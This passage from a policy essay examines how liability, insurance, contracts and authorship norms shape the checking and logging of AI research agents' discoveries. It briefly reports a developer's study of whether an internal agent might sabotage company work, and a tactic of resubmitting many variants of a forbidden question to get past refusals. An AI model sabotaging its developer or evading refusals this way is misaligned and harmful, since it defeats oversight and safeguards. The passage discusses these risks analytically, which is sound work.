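| Small aircraft | High: nearly 1,800 accidents in 1993 | Usually easy, because investigators examine the wreck | Dozens of deaths | Well developed |
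| Factories and mines in the 1910s | Very high | Easy | Hundreds of deaths in a mine disaster | Basic |
| Research agents | Unknown | Easy for an explosion, hard for slow injuries from a medicine | Possibly millions of deaths, if an agent helps someone make a dangerous pathogen | Only starting to form |

The effect of a liability rule is harder to measure when accidents are rare. Even with nearly 1,800 plane accidents a year, Helland and Tabarrok could barely detect the effect of the 1994 law in the raw accident rate. If research agents caused ten serious accidents a year, an 11% reduction would mean about one fewer, which is smaller than the normal variation from year to year. Researchers would have to look for changes in precautions instead, such as whether developers test for more hazards or keep fuller logs.

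We can also learn little about the largest harms from implants and small planes. Nuclear power may be a better comparison. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps what the US nuclear industry pays for an accident, but Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Catastrophic Liability* that the cap does not limit the harm itself. They would rely more on documentation and outside checks, as aviation does for flight software. Aviation regulators can enforce this because they have a detailed standard to check the software against, but no such standard exists yet for research agents.

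### Public reports attract lawsuits

Medical devices provide the closest evidence on whether good records expose a company to claims. US manufacturers must report injuries and malfunctions to the FDA, which normally publishes the reports. But from 1999 to 2019, for about 100 types of device, the agency let manufacturers file summaries that the public could not see. It received 5.8 million reports this way and ended the programme after journalists revealed it.

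Galasso and Luo found that lawsuits were more likely when there were more public reports, but not when there were more hidden ones. Federal law generally prevents patients from using manufacturers' mandatory reports as evidence in court, but lawyers can still search the public database to decide which companies to sue. Keeping a report out of court therefore does little to protect a company if anyone can read it.

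This supports the economic models' assumption that records help victims trace harm. It is weaker evidence that companies keep poor records to avoid lawsuits. People in the industry told Galasso and Luo that companies used the hidden system mainly to save paperwork, and companies with more deaths and serious injuries did not use it more.

Kierans and colleagues argue that better documentation reduces a responsible company's liability. They cite research in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that records of good safety management could help a nuclear operator. This is compatible with the device study, because records of precautions can help a company even though records of injuries attract claims. A research agent's log contains both kinds of information.

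### Confidential reporting in aviation

Pilots can report mistakes to a system designed to reduce their fear of punishment. The system began after TWA Flight 514 crashed into a mountain in Virginia in 1974. Other pilots had told their own airline about a similar danger, but NASA (2021) notes that the airline had no way to share the warning with its competitors.

NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976, with funding from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation. The FAA chose a neutral organisation because it thought pilots would not trust a system run by the agency that could punish them, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. NASA removes names from the reports before sharing them. The FAA generally does not fine pilots or suspend their licences for accidental violations that they report promptly, but this protection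 does not cover crimes or accidents.

NASA received about 400 reports a month at first, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, and now receives more than 100,000 a year. Pilots had legal protection from early on, so it can't easily explain the later growth. Online forms and greater awareness may have contributed. To measure the effect of protection, researchers would need to know how many pilots would report without it.

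The number of reports is also a poor measure of safety. NASA called a surge in reports in 2023 a sign of a "healthy safety culture", according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* treated a fall in reports to the foundation's programme as encouraging, though the foundation planned to check whether its members had grown tired of reporting. Aviation accidents have declined over the past 20 years, but aircraft and training have changed too.

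Reports prevent accidents only if someone acts on them. In an older article, InvestigateWest found that NASA's experts reviewed every report within three days but fully processed only 20%, because the system's budget had not grown with the number of reports. NASA also estimates that each report takes about 30 minutes to write, or some 50,000 hours a year in total, according to General Aviation News (2025).

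A similar system for research agents could be cheaper to run and more complete, because software can record a blocked command automatically, while a pilot has to decide to report a mistake. Sharing the reports would also be valuable because many laboratories may use the same model and encounter the same fault. But the software might not report errors it failed to detect, such as ranking a toxic result too low.

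The aviation reporting system protects pilots mainly from their regulator. Injured passengers can still sue the airline and seek evidence about the crash, so the system's popularity doesn't show that people need protection from victims' lawsuits before they will report mistakes.

### What hospitals learned from protecting reviews and admitting errors

Hospitals have protection closer to what an AI developer might want. Most states keep hospitals' internal reviews of doctors' work out of malpractice cases. The federal Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 also protects safety analyses that hospitals prepare for approved patient safety organisations, but not the patient's original medical record.

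Legal protection has not led hospital staff to report most injuries. In 2012, the US health department's inspector general found that hospital reporting systems had captured only about 14% of the harm to Medicare patients. Staff often did not realise they should report an event. Protection from lawsuits would not fix that, nor would it have helped the agent recognise that the liver reading was important.

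In the early 2000s, the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about errors and offering compensation when the care had been poor. Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that new claims per patient visit then fell by about a third, and lawsuits per visit by nearly two thirds. Claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan for part of that time, so the programme may not have caused the whole drop.

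Lambert and colleagues (2016) also looked at reporting, and found that staff at the University of Illinois filed nearly twice as many incident reports after a disclosure programme began, while claims fell by half. The programme also included investigations, support for staff and other changes, so the effect of each part is unknown. A later study compared Massachusetts hospitals with similar hospitals and found smaller benefits, at only some of the sites. None of these studies shows that fewer patients were injured.

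A drug company could adopt this approach by telling patients about the liver reading and offering to pay for their treatment, but it would take a much larger financial risk than a hospital does. A hospital usually knows which patient it harmed and roughly what the injury will cost. The drug company might have to contact everyone who had taken the medicine, including many whose liver disease had other causes.

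### Whether protected records deny victims evidence

Patients have a strong objection to protected safety records, because the hospital may hold the only proof of what went wrong. In 2004, Florida voters gave patients a constitutional right to see hospitals' records of harmful incidents. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that the federal act did not override that right.

Too much protection could also weaken a company's reason to prevent harm. If hiding the agent's log left patients with a 30% chance of winning a valid claim, the toxicity test from the earlier example would save the company $150,000 instead of $500,000. The test costs $200,000, so it would no longer be worth buying.

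Lawmakers could avoid much of this by protecting the company's analysis but not the underlying facts, as the federal hospital law tries to do. The patients' lawyers could obtain the agent's original log, including the liver reading, but not a later report in which the company's safety team discussed why the agent had dismissed that reading. The team could then speak frankly about the failure without creating new evidence against the company.

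This arrangement works only if the original log exists. Otherwise, a company could turn off automatic logging and record problems only in its protected reviews. A safe harbour for research agents should therefore protect a review only when the company has kept a complete log of the work reviewed. It could also require the company to report serious faults to a neutral organisation, so that other laboratories using the same agent hear about them.

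## How AI developers check and record machine-made discoveries

Developers of research agents still mostly decide for themselves what to check and record, whereas aviation and medicine have had decades to settle what pilots and hospitals should report. In mathematics, patents and injuries hardly matter, since nobody can patent a theorem and a wrong proof rarely leads to a lawsuit. If developers check their proofs carefully, they must have some other reason.

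### How a computer checks a proof

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that the release consisted of a four-page note and the source code, without a paper. The code is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

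A Lean file contains a statement of a theorem and a proof, and Lean checks only that the proof establishes the statement. If the statement misstates the intended theorem, a valid proof of it is of little use. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that positive whole numbers cannot satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. A two-line version in Lean looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

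Experts had already vetted the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the day after the release, describes the rest of the check. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem the code proved was the one in the library. Several proof checkers, some by outside programmers, then accepted the proof. They worked on an inert copy, so malicious code hidden in the original could not have interfered.

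Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran a separate check and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Rubinstein used Claude Code, an Anthropic product, to run the check, but the results came from Lean's own checker and an independently written one, and anyone can repeat the process with the published scripts.

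People could check the proof without trusting Anthropic or seeing how Claude found it. This makes mathematics unusually easy to verify, but it also removes a reason to keep a log of the agent's work. Rubinstein published a dated log of the checking, including the problems that came up, but it doesn't cover the discovery.

Knowing that a proof is correct is also different from understanding it. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the argument with help from several AI systems. The second draft was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen assumptions it did not prove in ordinary mathematical language.

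### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

A month earlier, OpenAI had released far more mathematics and checked it much less completely. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), on 6 October the company posted 722 manuscripts about progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on.

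About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, and Xena notes that the three withdrawn ones had none. This is weak evidence for Lean because all three papers failed because of the same mistake, so they amount to one event. About 55% of the papers had no Lean code, so a single mistake would fall in that group more often than not by chance alone. A better reason to trust Lean is that it rejects an argument that depends on a wrong sign.

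Lean can check only the parts of a paper that someone has formalised, or translated into code. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with code, about 38 had code that didn't even state the paper's main theorem. One paper's main result was a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code covered only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code covered everything. Xena's impression was that the company released the papers before it had finished formalising them.

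A similar gap appeared in December, when OpenAI released six papers disproving the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. They describe spaces with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. Lean accepted the central theorem, which gives one such space, but GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that the papers make further claims, such as that infinitely many exist.

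"Checked in Lean" can describe very different amounts of checking. A drug company could mislead people in the same way by advertising that a compound from its AI agent passed an independent test, without saying that the test measured only whether the compound stuck to its target.

### Cheap tools, critics and rivals

Developers now check so much probably mainly because checking has become easier. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) said that the correctness of the company's attempts at ten research problems was hard to establish without expert review. At about that time, mathematicians who wanted an AI system to formalise their papers had to design special workflows, according to Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*. By November, the three could offer a basic set of prompts for any paper under 150 pages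 that relied only on itself and Mathlib. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, says that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can now follow such instructions.

OpenAI's practice changed over the same period. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which OpenAI released after June 2026, provides Lean proofs for all ten results. Neither patent law nor liability law gave the company a new reason to provide them.

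Suppose a withdrawn proof would cost a developer $1 million in reputation, and 1% of its unchecked proofs are wrong. A check that catches every error is then worth $10,000 per proof, so the developer would spend a few hundred dollars on one without a legal incentive. It would not spend $200,000 on a toxicity test for the same benefit. These figures are invented, but they suggest that credit and liability rules could change behaviour most where checks are expensive.

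Even in mathematics, some checks require powerful computers. When Anthropic asked the Xena post's author to examine the company's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the 13 million lines of code were too much for the author's computer, so Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Criticism from mathematicians also put pressure on developers, but it grew in the same months that the tools improved, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, issued a statement criticising AI companies for using famous problems as benchmarks. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, says that OpenAI's response to that statement led to the creation of the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine members are unpaid and describe themselves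 as independent of the AI companies.

OpenAI had a practical need for advice. By 21 September, one internal model had solved more than 100 open problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, and the company was discussing how to tell mathematicians about them. AGMAI asked mathematicians for their views, received more than 600 replies and published its recommendations in AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). A week later, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* said that the company had drawn on them for the October release. It followed some more closely than others:

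| What AGMAI recommended for results nobody yet understands | What OpenAI provided in October |
|---|---|
| Formalise proofs as far as possible | Lean code with about 45% of the papers |
| Publish the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the cost for each result | Ten reasoning summaries and estimates of the computing used |
| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Statistics on the problems attempted |
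| Use a repository that no AI company controls | OpenAI's own repository on GitHub, with other options under discussion |
| Pay for work that helps people understand the results | A promise to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

The recommendations probably influenced what OpenAI disclosed more than whether it used Lean, since it had apparently formalised the ten earlier results before AGMAI existed. It had also published an account of the model's thinking for each of those results, but in October it published only ten such accounts for 722 manuscripts. If reputation were the only motive, the larger and more public release should have included at least as much detail per result. The effort of preparing hundreds of papers seems to have outweighed concern for reputation.

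Rivalry may encourage or discourage checking. In September, OpenAI used roughly 10,000 agents and millions of dollars to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been doing closely related work. Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had rushed to pursue a direction it learned about from them, and alleged that an OpenAI researcher wanted Alpöge left off the list of authors because Alpöge worked for Anthropic.

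These are allegations, but they show why a developer might hurry. Whoever finishes second may get little credit, so a developer that spends a month formalising a proof could lose the credit to a rival. But a rival's mathematicians are also well placed to find mistakes and have a strong incentive to publicise them.

### Who signs the paper

AI companies have different authorship customs, as Quanta Magazine reported in "What does authorship mean in the age of AI?" (November 2026). OpenAI signs papers as a company, while Anthropic lists Claude as an author. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, reserves authorship for people. Under the declaration, authors who take credit for a discovery also take responsibility for its correctness.

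Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* mentions several mathematicians who refused to sign the declaration because they thought an AI system should sometimes be the author of a valid proof it generated. The blog defends the declaration's position as a political choice, without claiming that it follows from the meaning of the word "author".

OpenAI argues that naming a human author for a proof its system generated would misrepresent the work, but it says that its staff helped prepare the manuscripts and that it takes responsibility for their correctness. The Computational Complexity (2026) blog suggests a different rule for models that a company has released for anyone to use. It treats these models as tools, so a researcher who solves a problem with one should disclose the model's role but need not add the company as an author. The US Patent Office also views AI systems as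 tools, though for a different purpose.

If these customs affected verification, the amount of checking should differ with the name on the paper. Four releases from 2026 show no such pattern:

| Release | Who received credit | What Lean covered |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ten results | OpenAI | All ten results |
| OpenAI's October release | OpenAI | Part of the release, and sometimes only part of a paper |
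| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge, working with Claude | The whole theorem |
| Four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture | OpenAI | The central theorem |

OpenAI kept the same authorship custom throughout, but its checking varied widely. Two companies with different customs used the same language for their most famous results. The number and importance of the results seem to explain more of the variation in checking than authorship customs do. Four releases cannot rule out a small effect of those customs, and the companies chose which results to publish.

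Authorship could still affect what happens after a mistake. OpenAI had accepted responsibility for its earlier results, and it withdrew the three October papers within a day. It suffered some embarrassment but paid no damages. If the only author is an AI system, readers need another way to find out who will answer questions and correct errors.

Scientists outside mathematics have raised the same concern. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, argues that agents do not qualify as authors because nobody can hold them morally responsible. Under this view, scientists who use an agent must oversee it carefully, disclose what it contributed and answer for the research. A university or journal could make these duties a condition of credit, which would connect authorship to oversight much more directly than patent law does. But a journal would need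 access to the agent's log to check whether the scientists had overseen the agent.

Credit also goes mainly to whoever finds a proof, although other people may do much of the checking. After the Riemann release, volunteers across the Lean community used their own time and computers to verify a proof that made Anthropic famous. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), by 32 mathematicians, calls for changes to academic incentives and for credit for people who take part in large collaborations. If universities rewarded checking, more researchers might volunteer for it. A developer that expected this free checking might then spend less on its own.

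### Slower checks in the natural sciences

Biologists have no equivalent of Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs, so projects in the natural sciences tend to keep people involved in testing predictions by experiment.

*The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies* (Swanson et al., 2025) describes a team of AI agents that held meetings about how to design nanobodies (small antibody fragments). One agent led the team, others acted as specialists, and another criticised their proposals. A human researcher set the goal and gave high-level feedback. The agents chose to modify four existing nanobodies and produced 92 designs. In laboratory tests, two of the designs bound better to recent variants of the coronavirus while still binding to the original strain.

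The researchers published transcripts of the meetings, so readers could see why the agents chose an approach and might notice a bad argument. All the authors were human.

*Robin* (Ghareeb and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent system that did a larger share of the scientific reasoning. The system, built by the non-profit research organisation FutureHouse, looked for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. It proposed helping certain eye cells clear away waste, suggested drugs to test and analysed the results of laboratory experiments that people carried out. It eventually settled on ripasudil, a drug already used for glaucoma, which helped cultured cells clear more waste.

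That result is far from showing that ripasudil helps patients. Doctors already use the drug, so there is some evidence on its safety, but a new disease may need a different dose or length of treatment. The paper credits Robin with all the hypotheses, experimental plans and data analyses in its main text, but lists only humans as authors. Such open credit to Robin would not help anyone seeking a US patent on the new use.

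Another system from the same group of researchers shows how useful a good record can be. *Kosmos* (Mitchener et al., 2025) describes an agent that analyses a data set for up to 12 hours, reading papers and writing code. Its report links each statement to the code or paper that supports it. Independent scientists checked a sample of statements from three reports and judged about 79% of them accurate. They judged about 86% of the statements based on data analysis accurate, but only about 58% of those that combined findings into an interpretation.

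The agent in the liver drug story failed at this kind of judgment. If real agents have the same weakness, logging every measurement will not be enough, and a company would do better to spend its money on people who question the agent's interpretations. Three reports are a small sample, though, and newer systems may perform better.

A-Lab, the robotic materials laboratory mentioned earlier, checked its results automatically, using software to interpret X-ray measurements of the powders it made. Leeman and colleagues (2024) re-examined those results and argued that the laboratory had not discovered any new materials, because the software had misidentified some compounds and others were already known. They could make this criticism because the laboratory had detailed data on every sample. Repeating the same automatic checks would probably have repeated the error.

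People decided different things in each project, and the projects recorded their work in different ways:

| Project | What people did | Record | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual Lab | Set the goal, gave feedback and tested the designs | Transcripts of agents' meetings | Laboratory binding tests |
| Robin | Chose the disease and ran the experiments | The system's hypotheses and analyses | Tests on cultured cells |
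| Kosmos | Supplied the data and the objective | Links from each statement to code or papers | Independent scientists rated a sample |

All three kept records that help other scientists judge whether a result is correct. A researcher who wants to publish would do this with or without a threat of lawsuits. None studied whether a finished product would hurt anyone, because none had reached that stage.

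Even less evidence is available on inventorship. Patent offices normally publish an application 18 months after its first filing, so outsiders may not yet be able to see applications from recent projects. A published application lists the inventors but doesn't explain how much an agent contributed. Comparing the application with the agent's log would directly test whether patent law distorts records, but only the company is likely to have both.

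### What developers say their safeguards are for

AI developers explain their safety measures in published frameworks, which mostly concern catastrophes. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is about risks of severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It covers AI that helps with biological or chemical weapons or cyberattacks, or that speeds up its own improvement. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* have a similar focus.

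These documents do not attribute their safeguards to lawsuits or the ownership of discoveries. The safeguards would do little for the liver patients, because a medicine that injured 300 people would be a disaster for them and for the drug company but would fall far below OpenAI's threshold. A framework might lead a developer to monitor an agent for signs that someone was designing a toxin, without anyone checking for readings that suggested an ordinary side effect.

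Developers give similar reasons in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in 2025, as a precaution it treated the system as highly capable in biology and added safeguards, including monitoring. The company had no definite evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but could not rule this out.

In its 2025 pilot sabotage risk report, Anthropic also considered whether Claude Opus 4, working as an agent inside the company, might use its access to undermine the company's work in ways that could later contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic judged the risk very low but not negligible, partly because of internal monitoring. This is a reason to log what an agent does even if it discovers nothing and nobody outside the company sues.

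Liability appears more often in documents for investors. Microsoft, which develops AI systems and has invested heavily in OpenAI, warns in its annual reports that problems with AI could harm its reputation or competitive position, or expose it to legal liability. The warning covers the whole AI business and does not explain why anyone logs a research agent's actions. Securities law also gives companies a reason to list every serious risk, since investors may sue over an omitted one. So a mention of liability in a filing does not show that engineers consider it when they design an agent.

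The absence of liability from a safety framework is equally weak evidence. California now requires the largest developers to publish frameworks on catastrophic risk, so these documents would focus on catastrophes whatever else worried the company. A developer also has little to gain from writing that it keeps logs to defend itself in court, because the patients' lawyers could quote this to suggest that the developer cared more about lawsuits than safety.

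Public examples probably make developers look more careful than they are, because a company with good logs may publish a paper about them, while one that lost its records will usually say nothing. The mathematics releases are easier to judge because anyone can run the code, but outsiders still see only the proofs a company chose to release.

No one can observe what the same developers would have done under different rules. If each error had cost OpenAI $1 million in damages, it might have formalised all 722 manuscripts, or it might have published only the ten it was surest of. The most useful evidence would be an internal budget request for better oversight, showing why managers approved it. If they approved it because of a lawyer's warning, legal privilege would often keep that warning confidential.

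## Insurance, commercial contracts and patent values

Companies seldom explain publicly why they paid for a safeguard, but their insurance policies and contracts show who expects to bear a loss. If credit and liability rules influence spending on research agents, some of that influence should appear in insurance premiums, developers' business terms and the prices buyers pay for patents.

### How an insurer could make a company safer

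Insurance can weaken or strengthen a company's reasons to take care. Suppose the drug company buys a policy that covers all injury claims for a fixed premium. The $200,000 toxicity test would still prevent $500,000 in expected claims, but the insurer would keep that saving, so the company would have no financial reason to run the test. If the insurer could confirm that the company had run it, and cut the premium by $400,000 in return, both would gain.

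An insurer can also send an auditor before it offers cover, or refuse to pay if the company fails to meet a condition such as keeping logs. A careful company could then also use its agent's logs to show that it deserves a lower premium.

Insurance can encourage safety only if someone would otherwise have to pay for the harm. In *Liability and Insurance Comments*, Weil and Arnold (2025) told a California working group on AI policy that a company that expects no claims has no reason to buy insurance. They argue that making insurance compulsory wouldn't solve this, because insurance wouldn't reflect the real risk if companies weren't liable for the harm they caused.

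### The new exclusions

So far, insurers have mostly responded to AI by limiting what they cover. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that remove cover for generative AI. The broadest applies to general liability policies and excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. A narrower form excludes only personal and advertising injury. A third, ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), is for policies that cover a company's products, and excludes injury or damage "arising out of" generative AI.

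According to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the definition includes any machine-learning model that can create content or responses, such as text, images or code. This would cover the language model behind a research agent.

If the drug company's policy contained the third clause, its insurer could refuse to pay for the liver injuries because an AI agent had designed the compound. The company would answer that a chemical caused the injuries, after people had tested it and a regulator had approved it. American courts often read "arising out of" broadly but tend to read exclusions narrowly, so either side might win. The agent's log would be important evidence, and the more work it showed the agent doing, the stronger the insurer's case would be. Like patent law, the exclusion could therefore discourage companies from keeping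 full records when the agent worked alone.

It is unclear how many policies contain these clauses. Alana McMullin, a defence lawyer, told Insurance Journal (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026) that more and more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use them. Insurance News' *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* says commercial insurers have gone from "discussing to implementing" exclusions. The law firm Fenwick says some insurers now cover AI explicitly, but exclusions are more common. None of these sources gives a count, and lawyers and brokers earn money from advising on gaps in cover.

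An exclusion applies equally to careful and careless companies, so it gives no direct reward for safety. It can still change behaviour, because an uninsured company bears its own losses. A large drug company that lost its cover would save the full $500,000 by running the toxicity test, so it might run the test after skipping it under a fixed premium. A biotechnology firm with only $5 million to lose would save $50,000, so it would skip the test, and its patients would have no insurer to pay them. Exclusions therefore make the judgment-proof problem worse for small companies.

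Business partners may put more pressure on these firms than courts do. In *What construction companies should know*, the insurance broker Gallagher warns builders that the exclusion can affect whether they comply with their contracts. Similarly, a biotechnology firm whose investors insist on full cover might have to buy a separate AI policy and answer the insurer's questions about its safeguards.

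In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla began offering a policy through Lloyd's of London that can pay out when an AI tool performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up that launched the same year, combines insurance with audits against its own standard for AI agents, which requires, among other things, logging what the system does. This links insurance to a safety practice, but these products seem to be aimed mainly at business tools such as chatbots. Insurers tend to keep their pricing confidential, so outsiders can't easily see whether a company with better logs pays less.

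### Do insurers reduce risk or just avoid it?

Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers can act as private regulators, because they have data on accidents and lose money when their customers are careless. Some of the best evidence comes from car insurance. Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman (2021) studied an American insurer that offered drivers a possible discount if they let a device record their driving for a few months. Drivers were about 30% safer while the device was recording.

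Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, however, argued in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers often do little to make their customers safer. An insurer that pays to discover a good precaution can't stop rivals from recommending it too, and it can protect itself more cheaply by raising prices or excluding the risk. In *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* (2010), Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed participants in the directors' liability insurance market and found that insurers did very little to monitor the companies they covered.

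Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods (2023) interviewed more than sixty people, including lawyers, insurers and investigators. They found that lawyers managing the response to a hack often discouraged investigators from writing down their findings, since victims might later obtain the report. As a result, companies insuring against hacking lost information that could have shown them which precautions worked. Lawyers could also discourage written findings after an accident with a research agent, leaving insurers without the same kind of information.

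Car insurers see enough crashes to estimate how much a safer driver saves them. No insurer has nearly as many claims involving AI research agents, so insurers can't tell whether an emergency stop justifies a discount of 2% or 20%. Until they can, the easy choice is to exclude the risk.

### The customer owns the discovery and carries the risk

The drug company gets little help from insurers, and Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and OpenAI's 2025 services agreement leave it little chance of recovering any of its losses from the AI developer. A summary in *OpenAI Business Terms*, from the contract-tracking website ConductAtlas, shows OpenAI keeping the same basic arrangement in 2026.

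| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the outputs | Customer | Customer |
| Who decides whether an output is fit to use | Customer | Customer |
| What the developer protects the customer from | Intellectual-property claims, but not over using a patented invention contained in an output | Intellectual-property claims, with exceptions |
| What the customer protects the developer from | Claims related to the customer's inputs or data, or to forbidden uses | Claims related to the customer's inputs, outputs or applications, or to forbidden uses |
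| Usual limit on what one can recover from the other | Fees for the previous 12 months | Fees for the previous 12 months, except after gross negligence or wilful misconduct |

These clauses transfer whatever rights the developer has in the liver compound, but they can't make anyone at the drug company its inventor. If the compound infringed a rival's patent, Anthropic's indemnity would not apply. If patients won $50 million from a drug company that had paid the developer $2 million in the past year, the company could normally recover no more than $2 million from the developer, even if the agent's design was at fault. For test versions of its products, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* set the limit at the lower of $1,000 and the year's fees.

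The patients never signed these contracts, so the limits do not bind them, and they could sue the developer for the full $50 million. The developer might then seek that money from its customer. OpenAI's agreement requires the customer to cover claims related to its outputs, and the agent's molecule is an output. Anthropic's indemnity is narrower, but it includes claims related to data the customer provided, and the liver reading came from the drug company's own robots. The usual limit on liability does not apply to either indemnity. Neither contract expressly excludes claims caused by the developer's ordinary carelessness, though a court might refuse to make the customer pay for that without clearer wording.

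The contracts also assign oversight to customers. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), customers who use its agents must provide "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", including clear limits and a review of what the agent does. A ConductAtlas record dates the new duties to 30 September 2026. The same terms withdraw OpenAI's protection against intellectual-property claims if the customer disabled or ignored relevant safety features. This directly rewards customers for using safeguards, but the protection covers claims over copying, not injuries.

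These terms give the drug company a strong incentive to check the agent's work, since the company gets the profits and pays for the mistakes. Weil and Arnold see no problem with companies dividing liability among themselves, except for harm to outsiders, such as the liver patients, who had no say in the contract.

The developer has much less reason to act. An alarm that cut the chance of the $50 million claim from 2% to 1% would be worth $500,000 to the drug company. If the developer faced only a $2 million contract claim, the alarm would be worth at most $20,000 to it. The developer might still build the alarm if it could sell it to a hundred drug companies, but it would have to convince them that the alarm worked, which is the difficulty De Chiara and colleagues identified. Large customers can negotiate better terms than these standard ones, but such contracts are usually confidential.

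### Customers who wanted fewer records

Developers keep some records of their own, and a dispute in 2026 showed what can make them change their policies. On 9 June, Anthropic began keeping prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, even for business customers whose contracts had promised zero retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) explains that some attacks can be seen only by looking across many requests. For example, an attacker might send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden question, hoping that one gets through.

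Many customers objected. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft restricted its internal use of the models and that privacy rules kept banks, healthcare providers and law firms from adopting them. After talking to more than 100 business customers, Anthropic announced a new system in September. Customers still have to store data that Anthropic's software can monitor, but in their own cloud accounts and under their own retention policies, according to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models*. Until that system was ready, eligible customers could use Claude Fable 5.1 with no retention. OpenAI had announced a similar change in August.

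Anthropic said it started keeping the records to catch misuse and changed the policy because customers found it hard to work with. It did not mention liability or patents. A company might leave a legal motive out of a public statement, but the sequence of events fits Anthropic's explanation.

Neither policy would have helped the liver patients much. Thirty days is far too short for a medicine that injures people years later, and software that looks for hackers would probably not flag a badly ranked test result. Under the new system, the drug company, which the patients would most likely sue, would also decide how long to keep the records.

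### If the developer takes a share

OpenAI has considered asking for a share of its customers' discoveries. In January 2026, its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested at Davos that it could take a "license to the drug that is discovered", The Information reported. OpenAI's Kevin Weil then said that the company would not claim individual users' discoveries and that Friar had meant partnerships with large organisations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries*.

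In February, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI might pay for a drug company's use of its models in return for a royalty, but had no such deals yet (Bloomberg Law, *Altman Says OpenAI May Back Firms Using AI for Drug Discovery*, 2026). The next day, the journalist Reed Albergotti predicted in *Why OpenAI’s drug royalties proposal won’t work* (2026) that the plan would fail. OpenAI announced a partnership with the drug maker Novo Nordisk in April, but neither company answered questions from The Daily Upside (*OpenAI Teams with Novo Nordisk to Speed Prescription Drug Development*), so it is unclear whether the deal includes a royalty.

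Software companies have profited from customers' drugs before. Schrödinger, which makes molecular-modelling software, helped found Nimbus Therapeutics and held shares in it. When Takeda bought one of Nimbus's experimental drugs for $4 billion up front, Schrödinger received about $147 million.

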